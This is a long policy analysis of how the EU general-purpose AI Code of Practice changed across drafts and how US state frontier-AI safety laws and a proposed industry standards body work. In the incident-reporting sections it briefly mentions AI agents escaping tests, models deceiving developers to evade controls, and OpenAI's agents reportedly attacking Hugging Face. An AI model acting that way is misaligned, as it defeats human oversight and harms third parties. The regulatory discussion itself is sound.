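| Security of weights | "Proportional" safeguards | In line with RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 "or equivalent" | A security goal that the company defines | Performance level up, then down |
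| Reporting | To the AI Office before release; reports public, with redactions | To the AI Office by release; a model card may do for the public | Public information "where necessary" | To the AI Office by release, with a possible delay; public summaries where necessary | Assurance down, except on incidents |
| Performance indicators | Promised | 49 proposed | None | None | Performance level and assurance up, then down |

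### From six risks to four

The second draft covered almost the same risks as the first but was more prescriptive. The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second listed five, but only because the chairs had put automated AI research under loss of human oversight. They also added a second list, which included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Companies would have had to consider this list when looking for further systemic risks, whereas the first draft had left that search entirely to them.

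A draft can also keep a risk on the list but define it more narrowly. In the first draft, manipulation included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The second draft covered only large-scale manipulation that depends on the special abilities of the most capable models. This was probably an improvement, since it is hard to see how a company would test for the oversimplification of knowledge, but it reduced what companies had to look for.

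The third draft cut the compulsory list to four risks by moving discrimination to an appendix of risks that companies could choose to consider. The risks on the second list became optional too. Discrimination was downgraded the most, since every company had previously had to assess it. Abuse material and intimate images had never been on the compulsory list, although critics sometimes treated all of these changes as deletions from it. In the first draft, the chairs had only asked participants how to deal with those two risks.

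A week later, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble also gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. On this view, the chairs had narrowed the law itself, which a code of practice has no authority to do.

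Google and Microsoft had pressed for a narrower list, at least on discrimination. The case for one starts from another part of the same definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not require an advanced model, and it often depends on how a bank or an employer uses the model, which the developer may never see. The chairs themselves had written in the second draft that a model's provider should be able to meaningfully assess any listed risk. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

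This argument is fairly strong for discrimination and weaker for abuse material. A developer is well placed to assess the risk of abuse material because it can remove abusive images from its training data and test whether the model will produce more of them. Cohere's framework already covered both child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. But a small image generator can produce abusive images as well as a large one can, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Putting the risk on the compulsory list would not have covered many of the models that people use to make these images.

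The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, was a compromise. It kept the four compulsory risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), but it also requires each company to list other risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then decide which are systemic. The examples include discrimination, privacy, abuse material and intimate images. A company can still conclude that none of these is systemic for its model, but it must go through the steps and describe them to the AI Office. On this point the unpublished last round of drafting made the text stricter, which fits Benifei's remark that negotiators had secured something on fundamental rights.

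### Outside tests and the decision to proceed

The first draft's rule on external evaluation required independent testing before release and listed no exemptions. That makes it look strict, but it applied only "as appropriate", and nobody had defined "sufficient" testing. The chairs asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

According to the chairs' note in the second draft, providers said that there were too few qualified evaluators and that a strict mandate could turn into a system of prior approval, while others wanted testing to be compulsory. The chairs then required a company to use outside assessors for each risk unless it could show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market and it had the expertise to do the work itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment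 and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The rule became more prescriptive, since someone could now check whether the conditions applied, but it also covered fewer models.

The comparison with models already on the market invited risk creep, because a company could skip outside assessment by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model. The later texts dealt with this reasonably well. The third draft required outside assessment unless a model was "sufficiently safe". The final chapter exempts a model only if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets certain conditions. The company makes this comparison itself, but it can no longer choose just any model on the market.

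The final chapter also weakened the requirements for outside evaluation before release but strengthened them afterwards. Under the third draft, outside evaluators would have assessed systemic risk before release, with tests of the model as one part of the work. The final version requires only the tests. If an evaluator finds that a model gives novices a lot of help with laboratory work, the company need not ask the evaluator whether to release it anyway. For evaluation after release, the second draft offered access to the deployed model, and the final chapter adds access to a version with the fewest safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what the model can do.

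The rule on whether to proceed changed more than any other. Under the first draft, a company would state when it would stop developing or deploying a model, and when it could continue despite that. One condition for continuing was "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis", so a company could have found a risk intolerable and still released the model because it judged the benefits to be larger. The second draft removed this exception. It would have required companies to bring the risk below the unacceptable level with a margin of safety and, where possible, to define their risk levels on a scale shared by all signatories.

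The third draft's main commitment was weaker, because comparing the risk with the company's criteria would only "inform" the decision. The final chapter is much clearer. A company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then reassess the risks before proceeding. These rules apply to development and use as well as release.

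None of this raised the performance level. Companies still write their own risk tiers, and there is no longer a shared scale. Suppose one company treats a model as unacceptable if it raises novices' success rate in the laboratory by 5 percentage points, and another sets the limit at 25. A model that raises the rate by 15 points would be unacceptable to the first company but not the second, and both could be following the code. The AI Office could reject the second company's justification, but the code doesn't specify what the limit should be.

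### Security levels and indicators

The change to the security requirements was simpler. In the first draft, the chairs called for safeguards proportional to the risk and asked participants which security standards should apply. Participants wanted something more concrete, so in the second draft the chairs named a benchmark, SL3, from a scale of security levels published by the research organisation RAND. A company at SL3 should be able to stop well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees from stealing its model weights. SL4 and SL5 concern attacks by states. The second draft also listed specific measures, including a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption whenever the company stores or moves them, and background checks on staff with access.

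The third draft made SL3 or its equivalent the minimum and added that companies would work towards the higher levels. The final chapter dropped the benchmark. A company now defines its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Many of the specific measures remain in an appendix.

The attackers are therefore much the same, but the required strength of the defence is not. "Non-state" attackers range from a bored teenager to a criminal syndicate with a large budget, and SL3 meant the syndicate. SL3 also had the advantage that a body other than the company maintained it. This is the clearest fall in performance level in the whole negotiation. (The final chapter also exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.)

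The chairs promised indicators in November 2024, proposed 49 for the safety section in December, and announced in March that there would be none. The indicators were marked as "potential" throughout, so dropping them did not release companies from any requirement. They do show what a code with numbers would have looked like.

| Proposed indicator | Target | How a company could meet it without becoming safer |
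|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for the highest tier of risk that are state of the art | 80% | Leave the weaker evaluations out of the report |
| Evaluations for the highest tier that someone has reproduced | 50% | Choose tests that are easy to repeat |
| Engineering hours spent on eliciting a model's abilities, compared with the largest project unrelated to safety | 75% | Split the large project into several small ones |
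| Research staff's hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | Relabel existing research |
| Time for outside evaluators to get access to a released model | 30 days | Hard to evade |

Some of these targets were very demanding. A company with 1,000 full-time researchers would have needed the equivalent of 100 people doing exploratory safety research. But most of the targets were easy to game, as the last column suggests, and the chairs had no evidence that 80% was better than 60% or 95%. The third draft explains that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. In the copyright section, according to its chairs, some features of the indicators moved into the measures themselves.

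The drafters were probably right to drop the percentages but wrong, I think, to drop the deadlines for outside evaluators. A better version might have kept a few simple numbers like these deadlines. Without the indicators and SL3, the final code contains very few harm-prevention requirements that an outsider could check against a number.

### What the AI Office and the public learn

The first draft would have put the AI Office in a strong position. It required companies to send the office a safety report before each important decision, and this had to be the same report they used internally. The chairs dropped both requirements within five weeks. Companies feared that sending a report in advance would suggest that they needed approval, so the report became due when they placed the model on the market. The final chapter relaxes the deadline slightly more by allowing a company acting in good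 faith to deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, with an interim report in the meantime.

Some respondents objected to sharing the internal report. They said that if every internal document might end up with the regulator, company lawyers would want to approve research into risks before staff began it. This seems plausible, and it would be bad. But a report written for the AI Office may leave out doubts that people expressed in the internal version. The second draft replaced the rule with a requirement that companies explain why they decided to release a model, which is useful but does not give the AI Office the internal report.

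The negotiation reduced what the public would see more than what the regulator would see. Under the first draft, companies would publish their frameworks and safety reports, except for sensitive passages. Providers said that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the second draft accepted model cards instead. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The final chapter keeps that condition and requires only summaries. A company may therefore conclude that it doesn't need to publish anything, and an outsider who disagrees has no document to use as evidence. Members of Parliament had these provisions in mind when they complained about last-minute changes to public transparency, but the drafts show that the requirements began to weaken in December.

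Incident reporting went the other way. The early drafts used the Act's wording, which required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The final chapter sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. These deadlines raise the performance level and are easy to check once an incident becomes known. However, the second draft only encouraged companies to report near misses, which the first would have required. That change could easily matter, because an AI agent that escapes from a test and does little damage might count as a near miss.

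Counting the commitments would give a misleading picture of how the requirements changed. The safety part of the code had 17 main headings in the first draft, 19 in the second, 16 in the third and 10 in the final version, but much of the fall came from merging headings. For instance, checks on whether a company's framework is adequate moved into the commitment on frameworks. These checks were required once a year in the first draft, every six months in the second, and once a year again in the final chapter.

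Merging commitments can also make a weakened rule harder to notice. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against employees who tell the AI Office about risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the final chapter instead expects companies to foster a healthy risk culture, and gives protection from retaliation as one example of how to do so. This is less prescriptive, although the difference may be small in practice because EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act.

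Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, thought the early revisions had gone fairly well. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he found that the text was becoming more specific, with less overreach and less underreach. That is a fair description of December 2024, but it is less accurate for the next seven months, when the rule on proceeding and the search for further risks improved while the numbers disappeared.

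### How much of the code companies were already doing

If companies already did most of what the code required, the complaint that it was unworkable would be much weaker. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure under the third draft's sixteen safety commitments. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most measures.

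METR's later count suggests that precedents were most common for deployment safeguards, accountability and model weight security, and less common for eliciting models' full capabilities. They were probably rarer still for protection against insiders, which hardly any company had mentioned in the White House study. Notifying the AI Office had no exact precedent because the office was new.

This is good evidence that most of the measures were feasible for a large developer. It does not show that companies already complied, and Stelling, Yang and colleagues warned against reading it as evidence of legal compliance. If twelve companies face ten measures and exactly five companies have a precedent for each measure, the average company has a precedent for only about four of the ten. The five companies may also differ from measure to measure, so there may be no company with a precedent for all ten.

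A relevant passage may also require much less than the measure does. For example, the statement "we protect our model weights" is a precedent for the security commitment, but not necessarily for SL3. And because the passages were voluntary, a company could delete one, whereas a signatory that ignores a measure in the code has to show the AI Office another way it meets the law.

### The final chapter beside the best and the typical framework

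The code requires considerably more than the typical framework of mid-2025 did. Its requirements include full elicitation and conditions for halting, which several frameworks still lacked when METR counted them five months after the code came out. A typical company that signed the safety chapter and took it seriously would have had to write new thresholds, hire outside evaluators and set up a system for reporting incidents.

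Even so, the two kinds of document are similar enough for one text to serve both purposes. In August, METR (2025) published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the code's safety chapter and also on METR's catalogue of company policies. METR did not promise that the framework would fully satisfy the code.

The comparison with the strongest frameworks, those of Anthropic and OpenAI, is mixed. The code asked for more in three important respects:

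- **Outside evaluation.** The code makes it the normal case for a model that may add risk. OpenAI's framework left it to the company's discretion, and Anthropic's promised only a review of procedure.
- **Range of risks.** Signatories must assess harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had just dropped from its framework, and must look for risks that are on nobody's list.
- **Freedom to change the rules.** A company can still revise its framework under the code, but it has to justify the changes to the AI Office. The code also has no counterpart to OpenAI's clause that lets it adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release.

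The code and the best frameworks had similar requirements on when to stop. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and Microsoft had a similar clause. The code turned this into a common rule that a signatory cannot drop on its own while it still relies on the code. This seemed a small gain in July 2025 but became a larger one when Anthropic removed its promise.

The code required less where the leading companies had been specific. OpenAI's framework describes what a model must be able to do to reach High or Critical in cybersecurity. The code requires measurable tiers but doesn't define them, so a signatory with vaguer or higher thresholds than OpenAI's might still comply. The same is true of security, where each company sets its own goal. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their frameworks in full, while the code requires only a summary, and sometimes no publication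 at all. If the leading companies had cut their policies back to what the code spells out, the public would have known less about their thresholds than before.

The code also covers fewer models than a company's own framework, which can apply to everything the company builds, including models it never sells. The code's reports are due when a company places a model on the EU market. Under the second draft, a company did not have to notify the AI Office of a large model if it had strong reason to believe it would not place the model on that market. The Act also requires providers to assess risks from development, but in late 2026 lawyers were disputing how far this applies to a laboratory's internal work.

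Much of the code's strictness depends on the risk tiers that each company writes and on whether the AI Office accepts them. The same sentence about "acceptable" risk could require one company to hold back a model for months and another to do nothing. Judging whether the negotiation made the companies safer would require comparing the tiers in several companies' reports. Those reports go to the AI Office in confidence, and the final chapter gives the public no right to see them.

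## What do laws add to the frameworks they require?

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. All three laws let the company decide how dangerous a model may be and which safeguards it needs, but the state can fine the company for breaking its own rules.

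California's legislators gave their reasons in the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. They found that frameworks had become an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires the most from companies that had no framework or a minimal one.

### SB 53 step by step

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year (including affiliates), need a framework. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has revenues of $400 million must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts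 at release, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover harmful manipulation, which signatories of the European code must assess.

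A large developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and testing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- responding to safety incidents
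- making sure that staff follow the framework
- managing risks from its own internal use of its models

The last topic is a useful addition, because a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer uses it. But the list leaves out three of the nine elements that METR found in companies' frameworks. A company does not have to say when it would halt deployment, when it would halt development, or whether its tests bring out everything a model can do.

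The word "approaches" also leaves companies a lot of freedom. A company could cover the topic by writing that it uses outside assessors when it thinks they would help. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

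A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

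Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. Only one category doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

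When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. This is a serious gap, because an escape that does little damage is the kind of warning a regulator would most want. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition.

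The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and outside testers and auditors get no protection from these rules, according to the committee's analysis.

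Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. They apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow their own framework, and to those that make materially false statements about their risks or compliance. For the smallest developer that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

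### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. The first, SB 1047, would have required safety measures before training, including the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two others for recommendations. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

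The legislature cut the new bill considerably in September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The committee's analysis lists the cuts, and CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows successive versions with the deleted words marked.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm; release no model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety protocol "in specific detail" | Publish a framework that describes the company's approach |
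| Independent audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with revenues above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenues above $500 million |
| Who can update the law's coverage | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
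| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The fall in penalties is larger than it looks. SB 1047 covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the developer of even the cheapest one could have been fined roughly $10 million for a first offence.

Other cuts are less visible. The incident categories no longer include some events that had not yet caused harm, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies would have had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but now they give the state confidential summaries instead.

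In its analysis, the committee attributes these cuts to "opposition concerns" but doesn't identify who asked for each one. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, these three welcomed the changes but still wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which they did not get. They also objected to the special whistleblower rules and the quarterly summaries.

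Some of the September amendments made the act stricter. They introduced the yearly review of the framework and the summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. They also widened the whistleblower rules from reports of false or misleading statements to reports of any violation of the act.

Removing the audits is hard to reconcile with the experts' report, which had emphasised independent evaluation. The revenue threshold is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He rejected that bill partly because a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, then signed one that also exempts many developers of large models from its main duties. The business groups made a similar point in their letter. The experts had warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

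Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did. That description was probably true, and it suggests that the law would require those companies to change little.

The state Senate had passed the earlier text 37 to 0, so a lack of votes in the legislature does not seem to have been the obstacle. The governor had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, which gave opponents leverage over this one. The final law is much weaker than either SB 1047 or the August 2025 text. But SB 1047 never took effect, so companies went from having no legal duty to having a modest one.

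### What New York and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

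The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53. Maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

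Even so, the New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's in several ways. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, which restores some of what California deleted. It must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred. It also needs a state office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months.

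That office, a new unit in the Department of Financial Services, may be the most important addition. Large developers will fund it in proportion to their size or in another share that the department sets, and they must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement resembles a licence application, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. The office can also make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has no comparable regulator for frameworks.

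Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, goes further on assurance by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The law's duty to have a framework begins on the same day, but by then the companies will already need one in California and New York, so the audits are the main change. Less than a year before Illinois adopted its requirement, California had deleted a similar one that would have begun in 2030.

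The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee from depending on the findings. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on company premises. The audit report must say whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail.

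The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. An auditor may therefore see evidence that the regulator does not, unless the regulator obtains it another way.

Lawmakers amended the provisions on auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of proprietary information in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, The X Radio reported. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens cannot sue.

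The audit is limited to whether a company complied with the law's section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. If that framework sets a threshold that no dangerous model would reach, an auditor could truthfully report that the company complied. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI, so whoever writes them will strongly influence how strict the audits are.

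Two further California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside verification and the registration of auditors, respectively. In Illinois, the company chooses its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the findings. A register can help because auditors also have a reason to be careful if the state can remove them from it.

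### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it can reduce that risk by making fewer of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer promises to have an outside group test every model before release. It releases ten models a year, and each time there is a 5% chance that a deadline or dispute makes it skip the test. If the attorney general discovers half of these breaches and always obtains the maximum fine of $1 million, the promise costs the company an average of 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $250,000 a year.

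| Maximum fine | Share of breaches discovered | Average yearly cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $250,000 |
| $1 million | 90%, with audits | $450,000 |
| $10 million | 50% | $2.5 million |
| $10 million | 90%, with audits | $4.5 million |

The company can eliminate any of these costs by changing "before every release" to "where appropriate". Supporters of stricter laws most often ask for heavier fines and better audits, which make this change more tempting but also make the company more likely to keep whatever promises remain. Whether the public is safer depends on which effect is larger, which could vary by promise.

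If the state itself required outside testing, a company would save nothing by changing its framework, and heavier fines would have only the good effect. This is the main reason to combine strong enforcement with minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

The incentive is probably modest under the present laws, since a $250,000 fine is trivial for a company with revenues above $500 million. Lawyers may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine. A company also has reasons to promise a lot, such as attracting customers and staff or persuading legislators that they need not go further. Under these laws, it can't be penalized for a promise it is certain to keep.

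The promises most at risk are those a company is unsure it can keep. These include some of the most valuable, such as a commitment to stop training if safeguards are inadequate. Nobody knows in advance how expensive stopping will be, and a company will be most tempted to break the commitment when a rival is ahead.

Anthropic made the opposite argument in its letter on SB 53. It said that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Both arguments can be right. SB 53 makes it hard for a company to drop its framework or quietly ignore it, but not to weaken it openly. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause, and nothing in the law's list of topics prevented this.

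A company might also keep its stricter promises in a separate document, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework, whatever its reasons. It is uncertain how much this would protect the company, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a court might decide that both documents qualify. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk management also applies to blog posts as well as frameworks, although it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

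### Which law has which counterweight

The three laws contain different protections against weak frameworks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Mandatory topics | Ten | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten |
| Minimum content for thresholds or safeguards | None | None in the statute | None |
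| Power to change the rules | Department of Technology advises on definitions | A state office can make rules | State agency recommends changes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Material for public comparison | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks and release reports | The same, plus audit reports and machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
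| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The mandatory topics require companies to say something about outside assessors and weight security. This broadens the weakest frameworks, but a vague sentence on each topic may be enough to comply. New York's "in detail" requirement could help if the state is willing to argue in court that a vague sentence does not meet it.

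Public comparison relies on embarrassment. When every large developer has to write about the same ten topics, journalists and researchers can compare the answers, and a company that weakens its text must publish a reason. Embarrassment probably matters more to a company that sells itself as careful. The answers are hard to interpret, though, when each company defines its own thresholds.

Audits mostly protect against a company failing to follow its framework. In Illinois, however, auditors who find a material deviation may also recommend improvements to the company's policies for complying with the law, and the company must publish the report. An auditor who wrote that a commitment was too vague to check would put some pressure on the company to rewrite it, though the law does not require a rewrite.

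New York's rulemaking power may be the strongest counterweight, because a regulator could revise detailed rules much faster than a legislature. But the law has not yet taken effect, and the office's power to set thresholds or safeguards has not been tested. If the office only set rules for forms and filing procedures, New York would require no stricter frameworks than California does.

A company that operates in all three states will in practice have to follow a combination of their rules, reporting incidents within 72 hours and undergoing an audit every year, wherever it is based. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the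 basis of a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The template saves companies from having to comply with three unrelated laws, but a weakness negotiated in California, such as the narrow definition of an incident, can also spread to the other states.

### Laws that would set the content

Legislators can remove the incentive to promise less by creating a duty that applies regardless of what a company has promised. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have been such a duty, and the EU's AI Act already requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. But someone has to decide what "unreasonable" means. If a court decides after an accident, companies get little guidance beforehand. If the legislature defines the term in the statute, the definition may soon be obsolete. Newsom raised this concern when he wrote that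 any framework for regulating frontier AI had to keep pace with the technology.

Legislators could instead give the job to a regulator. Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 calls for legislated AI standards and a regulator, whereas in the American model the company supplies the standard and the state enforces it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has so far offered only voluntary practices, and a House of Commons committee published a report on the subject, *Guardrails for growth*, in November 2026.

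A US federal law could raise or lower the requirements. President Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind, so it is doubtful that proposals such as the FRONTIER Act will pass. If Congress did pass a law, its effect would depend largely on whether it set a minimum that states could exceed or replaced the state laws.

The California and New York laws let those states accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would let a company comply with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require comparable independent audits. That condition gives companies that want a single national system a reason to accept audits in it. Congress could still override all three laws, and if it did so without requiring audits, the Illinois audits would end.

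## Can the companies run the standards body themselves?

Congress is deadlocked over AI and the president opposes a federal law, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to plan their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA gets most of its power from the federal government, which requires firms to join and supervises it. According to press accounts, the companies now intend to go ahead without the government.

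### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out the original idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. He proposed an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model. Companies would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

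The essay proposes including independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but does not require that they form a majority. Hassabis added the call for an independent majority in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He also said he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

The companies had a practical reason to want this. In June the Commerce Department had put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. With a published test, a company would at least know what it had to do. TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the essay within a day, although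 Elon Musk of xAI only called it "a good starting point for discussions".

The White House was considering something similar. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the president's chief of staff was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

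A different order had collapsed in May, hours before the president was due to sign it. It would have given the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that voluntary review could become mandatory. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the draft expressly ruled that out. Hassabis's plan made mandatory review an explicit goal, so anyone who shared Sacks's worry in May had more reason to object in August. It is unknown whether such objections stopped the second order.

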